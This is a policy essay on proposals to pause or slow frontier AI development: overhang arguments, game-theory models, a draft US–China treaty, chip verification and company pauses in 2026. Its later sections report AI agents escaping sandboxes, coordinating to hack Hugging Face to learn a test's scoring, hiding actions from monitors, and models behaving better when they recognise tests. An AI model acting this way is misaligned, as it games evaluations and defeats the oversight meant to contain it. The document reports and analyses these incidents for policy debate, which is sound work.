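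Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, thinks experience has settled the matter. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, she recalls AI safety experts in Berkeley telling her that extinction was too weird for a mass movement. Three years later, the former presidential candidate Mitt Romney called extinction risk from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority". Romney's statement is good evidence that those experts were wrong about what a mainstream politician could say. It is much less relevant to whether demanding a ban helps, since he could treat extinction risk as a priority and still prefer ordinary regulation.

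### Whether a pause would make AI less safe

The most developed case that a pause would do harm is *AI pause will likely backfire*, a September 2023 essay by the AI researcher Nora Belrose. She argues that alignment depends on feedback. Researchers watch how a model behaves, correct what goes wrong and try again, because hardly anyone gets a complex system right the first time. If governments froze development at GPT-4, researchers could test their ideas only on GPT-4 or something weaker.

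Belrose supports this with the history of the field. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study, so they worked mainly on theory, and she thinks most of that theory turned out to be useless or misleading. She expects the same to happen in a pause, with researchers coming to accept plausible mistakes because nobody can test them. But researchers in a pause would still have the existing models to study, and theorists in 2015 had nothing comparable. The field was also tiny then, and might have achieved little even with such models.

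Belrose is also more optimistic about alignment than most people who want a pause. Developers can read and rewrite every connection in an artificial neural network, which nobody can do with a child's brain. Because training adjusts the whole network, she thinks it would almost surely weaken a secret plan to harm people, since such a plan does nothing to improve a model's scores. One reader replied that planning and gathering knowledge do improve scores, and could lead a capable model to seek power. Researchers might then be unable to tell a model that behaves well everywhere from one that has only learned to behave well in training. Researchers have since found that some models recognise tests and behave better during them, which strengthens this reply.

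In 2023, Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned. If it was already that well aligned, researchers had little left to learn from it and needed stronger models. Amodei also saw little use in a pause at the time. The models of 2026 are far more capable and misbehave in more serious ways, so a pause now would leave researchers with plenty to study. The objection persists, though, because Bostrom uses the same reasoning to argue for saving a pause until models are near human level.

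Belrose also warns that governments might require approval for safety research, in case it made models more capable, and that this would slow it down. A law could exempt safety work, but she considers alignment and capability almost inseparable. The training that made chatbots obey instructions, for example, also made them much more useful. An exemption broad enough to cover such work would let much ordinary development continue.

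#### How much progress could pile up

Belrose's other main argument is about overhang, the sudden progress developers could make when a pause ends because chips or methods improved in the meantime. She assumes that computation per dollar would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. After ten years, the same money would buy 16 times as much computation, and after twenty years 256 times as much. Existing models would also improve during the pause, since cheaper chips would let them spend longer on each problem and check more of their own work.

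Belrose thinks a long pause is dangerous because progress could be sudden when it ends. When progress is gradual, developers can use well-tested models to help align slightly stronger ones. After a pause, they might go directly to a much more capable model and have little time to notice and correct its faults.

The size of the jump depends on what people are still allowed to do during the pause. Suppose that before the pause, chips improve at Belrose's rate, and each year better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability and companies double their spending on the largest training run. Over five years, chips contribute a factor of 4, algorithms a factor of 32 and spending another factor of 32. Together, these make the largest run effectively 4,096 times bigger, a doubling every five months.

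Now suppose that governments stop frontier training for those five years and then lift the ban in a single day.

| What continues during the pause | Growth in effective computation by the restart | Normal progress that arrives at once | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips only | 4 times | 10 months | 4 years 2 months |
| Better chips and algorithms | 128 times | 2 years 11 months | 2 years 1 month |
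| Better chips and algorithms, and growing budgets and clusters | 4,096 times | 5 years | None |

If only chips improve during a pause, developers then make ten months of progress in one step, but more than four years later than they otherwise would have. If everything except the training runs continues, they make five years of progress in one step, and the pause causes no lasting delay. Belrose's worry is therefore most serious for a pause that forbids only large training runs.

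In each of these cases, the first model after the pause is no more capable than the one developers would have built by then without a pause. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* distinguishes between an overhang that makes a pause less helpful than it first appears and one that makes it worse than no pause. A pause is worse than no pause only if the harm from the sudden jump outweighs everything people gain from the delay, including safety research on existing models. In the middle row, for example, the danger of taking almost three years of progress at once would have to outweigh the benefits of two years of delay.

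Short pauses create a much smaller problem. On the same assumptions, chips would improve by about 15 percent in six months. If algorithms and budgets grew as well, the combined increase would be about 2.3 times, equal to six months of normal progress. Developers would still have to adjust, but the jump would be much smaller than five years' worth of progress.

Chips might also improve more slowly during a pause, because AI companies would have less reason to buy them. A reader of the overhang essay called it implausible that a few laboratories drive all the demand, since people also buy such chips for games and would keep using existing AI models. AI now accounts for most spending on the most advanced chips, so demand from games matters less than it once did. Demand from existing models is a stronger objection, because running them for hundreds of millions of people takes a very large number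 of chips.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* considers a five-year worldwide ban on AI progress and finds no clear examples of other technologies whose progress jumped after a pause. Land speed records came closest, but the faster progress did not last and few people were working on them. The US Navy may have gone through something similar between the world wars, though the other great powers' navies did not. One reader suggested that AI could still be an exception because it may depend mostly on computation, which would keep getting cheaper during a ban. Progress in many other fields depends mostly on research into the technology itself, which stops when the work stops.

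Governments could avoid most of the jump by lifting the limit in stages. If they let the largest run double in effective size every five months after the restart, developers would advance at the old pace and stay behind where they would have been without the pause. Belrose doubts that politicians would stick to a careful schedule, especially if rival countries were gaining ground. Her doubt is reasonable, because a five-year pause would turn into permanent regulation, and companies with idle clusters would lobby every year to end it.

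#### The pause governments would actually pass

Belrose distinguishes the pause campaigners would design from the one governments would probably pass. She expects the government version to leave out some countries, and she thinks companies would exploit loopholes, for instance by building models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 and using them more efficiently. The least cautious researchers might move to companies in countries without a pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a related problem. The companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey, so a badly enforced pause could give the lead to those that care least.

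Some supporters answer that a national pause is a stop-gap on the way to international rules. In the discussion under *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose replied that no one can assume it would lead there, and asked whether it would be worse than no pause if it did not. That is a fair question for anyone who wants one country to go first, but it has less force against people who want a pause to begin only once the main competitors have agreed. Belrose also opposes a worldwide pause, because she thinks the authority needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny, but that objection concerns the enforcer and is unrelated to delaying safety research.

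### How far each objection holds

The distraction objection is probably wrong about ordinary readers. The best available experiments found no consistent fall in concern about present harms, and the one worrying result did not recur in a larger sample. The objection could still be right about newsrooms, funders and regulators, whom nobody has tested. West's complaint should still be taken seriously whatever such tests find, because a law that applies only to future models does not cover today's products.

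The claim that demanding a ban blocks modest rules is unproven. The flank experiments suggest that radical demands made peacefully have little effect on support for moderates, and three states have passed laws as calls for a ban grew. Campaigners could still delay safety rules by opposing a modest bill for not going far enough. This criticism applies much less to those who call for a ban but also support the bill.

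Belrose's objection is the strongest of the three, but how well it holds up depends on how governments design the pause. It is a serious argument against a long pause that stops only the largest training runs, leaves out major competitors and ends all at once. The objection is weak if the pause lasts only a few months, or if a longer one also limits the growth of computing clusters and ends in stages. Her claim that researchers need stronger models is less persuasive now than it was in 2023, because they have not yet explained the behaviour of the models they already have.

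## Whether rival states could agree to stop and check each other

The most common practical objection to a halt is that if one country stops, another will not. Roussel and colleagues quote a critic at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who thought a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

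Some advocates of a halt accept much of this. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain only about six months by stopping alone. If China stopped too, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want a worldwide agreement led by the two countries. Such an agreement is possible only if each government would rather stop than race and can check that the other has stopped.

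### When a pause is in a country's own interest

Roussel and colleagues study the first condition with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In their model, two countries competing to build superintelligence each choose to race or pause. A country that pauses makes its own project completely safe and may still win later. If the winner raced, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control, which harms both countries.

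A safe win is worth 1. The loser of a safe contest gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so if W is 1 the loser gets nothing. If control is lost, each country loses C, which can be greater than 1 because extinction is worse than coming second.

Racing improves a country's chances of winning. Two equally capable countries each win half the time if they make the same choice. In the paper's main example, if one races while the other pauses, the one that races wins about 82 percent of the time.

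The paper varies the cost of losing control and keeps the risk at 15 percent, but one can also vary the risk. Suppose that W is 1 and that losing control would cost each country five times what a safe win is worth. If a country believes that racing carries a 5 percent risk, it can expect these payoffs:

| Its own choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| Race | 0.57 | 0.23 |

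The 0.57, for example, comes from winning 82 percent of the time, with each win worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.70 on average. Racing gives a higher value in both columns, so both countries race and get 0.23 each, although they would get 0.50 each if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people who say a moratorium cannot work usually have it in mind.

If the country believes the risk is 15 percent, the payoffs change:

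| Its own choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| Race | 0.08 | −0.33 |

If the risk is below about 6.5 percent, a country does better to race even if its rival pauses. Between about 6.5 and 22 percent, it does better to pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races. Above about 22 percent, it should pause whatever its rival does.

In the paper's own terms, a country should answer a pause with a pause when

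C ≥ (W/r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1.

Here r is the risk from racing, P is the country's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and σ measures uncertainty. The larger σ is, the less a lead or a sprint helps. With r at 0.15, σ at 0.1, W at 1 and equal rivals, the condition holds once C reaches about 1.6. Once C reaches about 8.9, a country should pause whatever its rival does. If σ is 0.2, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

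These values are not extreme. Someone who thinks that losing control could mean extinction would put C far above 1.6. The model therefore refutes the claim that a self-interested country must always race, but it does not show what real governments believe.

The second table also shows how sure a country should be that its rival will pause before it pauses too. At a 15 percent risk, it should pause if it thinks the chance is at least 20 percent, because pausing alone would leave it only slightly worse off and a shared pause would leave it much better off. At an 8 percent risk, it would need to be about 73 percent sure. Governments that think the risk is high could therefore accept imperfect inspections, while those that think it is lower would need very good ones.

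### When the two sides see different risks

The model's most important gap is that it gives both countries the same view of the danger. Roussel and colleagues list differing beliefs among the extensions they have not yet studied. Suppose American leaders put the risk at 15 percent and Chinese leaders put it at 5 percent. China would then race whatever the United States did. American leaders who knew this would compare −0.43 with −0.33 and race as well, so one unworried government is enough to prevent a moratorium.

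But China would gain only 0.07 by racing against a country that had paused. A reward for joining the moratorium, or a guaranteed penalty for breaking it, could change China's choice if it were slightly larger than that gain. If inspectors caught only half of all cheating, the penalty would have to be twice as large.

A country that is behind also has more to gain from racing. If the leader would win nine times out of ten and C is 2, then under the formulas the leader would pause whatever happens and the other country would race. This matters because American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to an estimate cited in Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

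Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and new safety institutes as evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain, so we can learn little from it about leaders in Beijing. In the model, a pause is completely safe and the countries choose only once. Real leaders could change course after an election or an accident, which makes a promise to pause for years less credible.

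### A treaty with inspectors

In the draft treaty, the United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council, and each can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement. The treaty bans training a new model with more than 10^24 operations, or training an existing one further with more than 10^23. Training runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who check that the code uses only permitted techniques. Smaller runs need no approval.

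These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limits low to leave a margin for better algorithms and unexpected abilities. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could exempt work such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

To enforce the limits, each government would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Governments would register the location, type and serial numbers of the chips, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had supervised their destruction. Private owners could keep their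 chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half capacity would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years for 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore train a minor model but would struggle to exceed the main limit.

Finding the clusters is harder. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. To find the small ones, inspectors would need sales records, whistleblowers and help from local police. A government that was itself hiding chips would not offer that help, so the draft also gives other countries the right to demand inspections.

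#### What older treaties suggest

States have accepted intrusive checks before. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years under START I, a 1991 nuclear weapons treaty. Countries have also declared 97 production sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* draws the opposite lesson from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five countries were recognised nuclear powers when the treaty was ratified, and four more have acquired the bomb since. The article argues that American protection of allies has done far more than the treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues concede that countries have got round the treaty, and they insist that nobody may build superintelligence even once. By that standard, the record on nuclear weapons would be a failure, even though most countries have never built any.

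AI chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists the main bottlenecks. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory they need. Governments could therefore stop all production, and nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. Stopping production would not account for the chips that people already own.

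#### Telling training from ordinary use

Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what the chips are being used for. An agreement would ban large-scale training but allow inference, which means running a finished model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips can detect training that an operator has hidden within declared inference. In the usual kind of training, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so their power use follows a rhythm. An operator can weaken this signal only by varying the amount of real work in each step, and even then the test catches most long training runs within a day.

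However, a rival may not trust such a meter. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that even a suspicion that somebody can fool the monitors might undermine an agreement. As a last resort, countries could switch their chips off and let their rivals' inspectors confirm it, but they would then lose the income from existing models. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests a cheaper alternative that needs no new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the AI companies, with access to the buildings, staff messages and work records. They would probably catch a company breaking the rules, but not a secret government laboratory.

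The draft treaty may already be out of date in one way. Its limits apply mainly to training, and Scher and colleagues warn that governments would also have to control inference once AI could do much of the work of AI research. METR's study of figures from Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that developers are close to this point, if they have not already reached it. An agreement signed now would therefore need more intrusive monitoring than the draft sets out.

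### Chips that cannot train

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a plan for what they call a hardwired pause. One of them, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, promoted it after the November elections in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026). He calls for factories to stop making chips that can train AI and to make "inference-only" chips instead, which can only run approved models. Such a chip would be useless for developing more advanced AI, even if somebody stole it or smuggled it abroad.

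The strictest version builds the structure and weights of one approved model into the chip's circuits. According to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, which some of the researchers wrote, such chips already exist but are not very attractive to buyers because developers often replace their frontier models. A long pause would remove that drawback. It would also make mistakes more serious, because the owner of such a chip could not retrain the model if researchers later found a dangerous fault in it.

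The pause would last about ten years, and governments would phase out the old chips as new ones became available. Until the old chips were gone, governments would have to register them and check that nobody was training on them. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley and one of the researchers, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the tools for this are still in development. The first years would therefore depend on much the same inspections as the draft treaty. The plan would have an advantage over the treaty only later, when inspectors had fewer dangerous chips to watch.

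#### Could governments find 99.9 percent of the chips?

Krueger writes that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. His article does not derive the figure, but Fithian gives some of the reasoning. AI chips are expensive, so companies leave records when they make them, sell them and deduct their cost from taxes. An American business that hid $10 million of computers from the tax authorities would lose a large deduction.

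The tax deduction is a good reason to expect most companies to declare their chips, but a secret state laboratory does not need one. Smuggling cases also show that paper trails can mislead. *5G CATS* (2026) reports that police arrested the owner of a Californian server business in October 2026. Prosecutors allege that the business sent more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, using false paperwork about the buyers. In an earlier case, the alleged exports went on for almost three years before prosecutors brought charges. Investigators eventually reconstructed these deliveries, but inspectors who took years to find a training run would be too late to prevent it.

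The missing 0.1 percent might also be a lot of chips. If the world has 20 million chips as powerful as an H100, 20,000 would remain hidden. Smugglers reportedly moved about $1 billion of Nvidia chips into restricted countries in three months of 2025, equivalent in value to about 32,000 H100s at the draft treaty's prices. But those smugglers were evading American export controls, and a Chinese government that wanted to keep an agreement could look for smuggled chips inside China.

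Whether 20,000 hidden chips matter depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. Running together at half capacity, they would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about 14 hours. But Fithian says OpenAI probably needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. With 20,000 similar chips, a cheater would need at least 20 to 30 months to match Astra, and longer to surpass it. Even if Krueger's figure is right, that would be nowhere near good enough to enforce the draft treaty, but it might be good enough to keep a cheater from overtaking the frontier for a few years.

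The figure is plausible if both governments search honestly, but much less plausible if one of them is hiding chips. Fithian argues that cheating would take an enormous number of chips, and that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. That is reassuring for now, and it is a reason for governments to act before China has more.

### How such an agreement would end

Countries might never sign an agreement they can't leave, but one that is easy to leave might not last. Finke's paper, presented at a workshop in July 2026, considers an agreement between China and NATO members to cap the computation used to train a model. Once some condition is met, the countries would start raising the cap in steps instead of ending all restrictions at once.

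Finke looked for precedents in major agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them sets specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly explain how a single country can withdraw.

He judges possible conditions by four standards, ranked in this order: whether a condition tracks the real danger, leaves countries some freedom to change their minds, is easy to verify, and has worked in earlier treaties. These standards conflict, since a condition that is easy to verify may not track the danger. Companies would also try to satisfy the letter of any condition, while people who wanted to keep the limits might claim it had not been met.

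A fixed time limit is the easiest condition to verify, but companies expecting it to expire could spend the last year preparing to race. A council of experts could judge the danger directly, but governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently and resent being overruled. Finke also considers a list of technical problems that researchers would have to solve, such as proving mathematically that an AI system meets its safety requirements. Such a list would be clearer, but nobody knows whether solving them would be enough.

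He recommends a compromise in which the agreement would run for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development. This is sensible, because researchers should know more by then. But it postpones the hardest negotiation until after countries have given up some of their freedom to act, and a cautious government may want to know the conditions before it signs.

Countries could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members would have time to respond if an outsider started to build one. Four months is short, however, and a government could secretly prepare to leave for a year before giving notice. The hardwired pause would reduce that danger, because a country that had replaced its training chips would have to make new ones before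 it could race. The need for new chips would also delay development once everyone agreed that it was safe to resume.

The draft treaty sets stricter conditions for ending the restrictions. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment research has years of proven success, experts agree that its methods work, and there is strong protection against misuse. They do not define any of these conditions precisely. Because the Executive Council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place by refusing to agree, as Bostrom fears with any permanent ban.

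### Better algorithms and secret research

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a task that took 100,000 chips at first would take about 410 after five years and 15 after eight. The last figure is below the draft treaty's limit for undeclared clusters, so on this trend no register of chips could support a ten-year pause. The researchers who proposed the hardwired pause accept that its length depends on how fast training becomes more efficient.

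Progress might slow during a pause, because researchers test many new ideas with large experiments. But a single discovery could undo years of limits. Scher and colleagues cite one estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

They would therefore ban some research as well, though they admit this is normally a bad idea. They think a ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Inspectors would interview some of them, and whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would help. These checks are weaker than counting chips, because two people can work out a better training method on a whiteboard. But the two would still need a large cluster to test whether it worked at the frontier, so limits on chips and on research support each other.

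AI models that do research are harder to control than human researchers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers automatically scanning people's questions to AI models and the models' answers to spot forbidden research. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, scanning would work well only if it covered almost every relevant cluster. It would also mean monitoring the conversations of hundreds of millions of people. Inference-only chips would stop a model from training its successor, but an approved model could still help somebody design a better training method for a secret site.

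### Enforcement by force

Economic pressure may not stop a government that believes superintelligence would make it supreme. In his 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted them to fear a war less than a broken moratorium, and wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs. He did not propose nuclear strikes on data centres.

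MIRI's draft is milder in tone but does not rule out force. It begins with diplomacy and sanctions and, after a process for settling disputes, allows unspecified other means to disrupt a dangerous project. Aaron Scher includes destroying infrastructure among the possible penalties in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the treaty.

Yudkowsky believes superintelligence would kill everyone, so he considers a war that leaves survivors the lesser evil. This reasoning is much harder to accept for someone less certain. Suppose a suspicious cluster has a 1 percent chance of producing a superintelligence, and a superintelligence would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. Bombing the cluster would then prevent a 0.5 percent chance of extinction. If the cluster belongs to a nuclear power, the chance that the attack starts a nuclear war could easily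 be higher than that. The attacker may also be wrong about the cluster, because a large data centre doing permitted work looks much the same from the air as one doing banned work.

A threat of force is therefore most credible against small countries, whose clusters matter least. Neither the United States nor China could safely bomb the other's data centres, so an agreement between them would depend mainly on inspections and on each side's fear that if it left, the other would start racing too. The draft would also gather each country's chips in a few known places, which makes them easier to watch and to attack. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage because it deters cheating, but a general worried about a surprise attack might disagree.

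### Who would hold the power

Critics also worry that governments that can track chips, read training code and question researchers could use the same tools to spy on their opponents. Scher and colleagues admit this, but argue that racing is worse, because a successful developer might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a strong reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting the surveillance long before the danger it is meant to prevent.

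Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, openness and shared international control as safeguards. But the Executive Council would begin with only two members, the United States and China, and either could veto the rules that other countries would have to follow. Scher and colleagues defend this as realistic because these two countries lead the field. The arrangement would also give them lasting control over a technology on which every other economy may come to depend.

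A halt could entrench companies as well as governments. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) quotes David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates. He estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and expects whoever has the strongest model during a freeze to dominate the market. The draft treaty is open to this objection because it lets companies run the large models they already have while forbidding anyone else to train models that match them. The hardwired pause could worsen the problem, since the choice of approved models would determine which products factories build into chips. Governments could respond by capping prices or making the leading companies license their models to competitors.

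### Washington and Beijing at the end of 2026

Neither the United States nor China has accepted limits of this kind. Nautilus reported in November that both governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), President Trump opposes slowing for fear of China, and in September he dismissed the risks themselves. The two countries therefore remain far from a treaty that would let each send inspectors into the other's data centres.

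Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who worked on the hardwired pause, told Nautilus that political willingness may be the hardest part of the plan. He thinks this willingness could change within months if cyberattacks crippled important infrastructure, and that the United States could encourage China by pausing alone for a while. Scher and colleagues would start with small steps to build confidence and make each side's work more visible, then add limits as trust grew.

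People who object that a rival would not stop usually mean China, but the objection could also apply to the United States. In the model, a country that sees little risk races even when its rival has paused, and the United States is such a country if Trump acts on what he says in public.

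## AI companies that paused and asked to be slowed in 2026

Companies could slow down without a treaty, and Anthropic had once promised to. The safety policy it first published in 2023 committed it to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge, a change Transformer covered in *The end of voluntary pauses*. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

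The change fits Amodei's theory of how Anthropic does good, which he calls a race to the top: Anthropic adopts careful practices, and competitors copy them because recruits and customers like them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Amodei thinks this works best for the leading company, though he admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. A company that believes this will be reluctant to fall behind by pausing alone. But a pledge that applies only to a company with a comfortable lead doesn't help in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

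Transformer's headline was premature. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had each interrupted part of their work twice.

### The incidents behind the pauses

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when a group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring program worked. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they coordinated well enough to sacrifice copies of themselves for the group, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* recounts.

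Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Amodei says the incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, were similar to OpenAI's but less severe. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

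Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Some commentators blame these incidents on an uncontrollable technology and others blame ordinary negligence. The difference matters for deciding how long to pause, although the blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considers it irrelevant because the danger is real either way. A company can correct a careless configuration in days or weeks. If training gives agents aims that nobody intended, better containment won't remove those aims, and each stronger model will be harder to contain. The incidents suggest both causes. Mistakes by staff let some of the agents out, but nobody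 had asked the agents to attack anyone.

### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which it was meant to work. The company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, from mid-September, reports that training of GPT-6 Astra stopped for a little more than two weeks and that OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. However, OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* (2026) gives 28 August as the date that run went ahead.

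At the end of August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking tests and had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error stage of training that follows pretraining.

| | What stopped | What continued | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training of its latest models | Safety work, with more resources | About two weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI's judgement that its controls were stronger |
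| Anthropic, August | External hacking tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Other training | Several weeks | Unclear |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Security testing and repairs | 11 days | Repairs, tighter network limits and better monitoring |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next flagship model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks, until January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress on safety and security |

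OpenAI reported on 23 October that its September pause had ended on 1 October. Before resuming training, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired those flaws and restricted internet access.

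The pause was evidently useful, because OpenAI found many more holes than the one that had caused it. But since it found so many in 11 days, it probably has not found them all. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a capable agent could do so with some effort.

Outsiders had little part in the decision to restart. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, The Straits Times reports.

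Anthropic's delay, unlike OpenAI's pauses, was not a response to an incident. Amodei says the company acted in advance to hold itself to a higher standard. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Diario TI reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others will follow. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models.

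The company will also wait 14 days before using an advanced new model to help build its successors. Amodei recommends that everyone wait 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a new frontier model every 90 days, each model could work on the next one for 76 days after a 14-day wait, 30 days after a 60-day wait, and not at all after a 90-day wait. Older models could keep helping throughout, so even a 90-day wait would not stop AI from speeding up research. The 14-day wait would probably slow research very little. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from immediately starting on the next.

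### What the employees asked for

About three weeks before OpenAI announced its first pause, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could accelerate progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

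Unlike the signatories of the 2023 letter, the employees want governments to prepare a means of slowing AI development for possible later use. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they do not ask for a stop or a pause. A government could grant the whole request without delaying any training run. Zvi Mowshowitz strongly endorses the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* but would go somewhat further.

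The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. Their seniority makes the statement better evidence of what company leaders believe, but it also means that signing took less courage. The signatories' opinions vary. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race" and wants everyone to coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

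Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggests that recent regulation may explain it. Anthropic had already suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government could therefore interrupt the sale of a model, but it did not yet have a way to slow the automated research that produces the next model, and the employees were asking for one.

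### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei proposed a plan under which companies would do more. Each company would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

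According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, the time gained would go to alignment, testing, better day-to-day operations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Unlike a moratorium, the plan would let companies keep training models.

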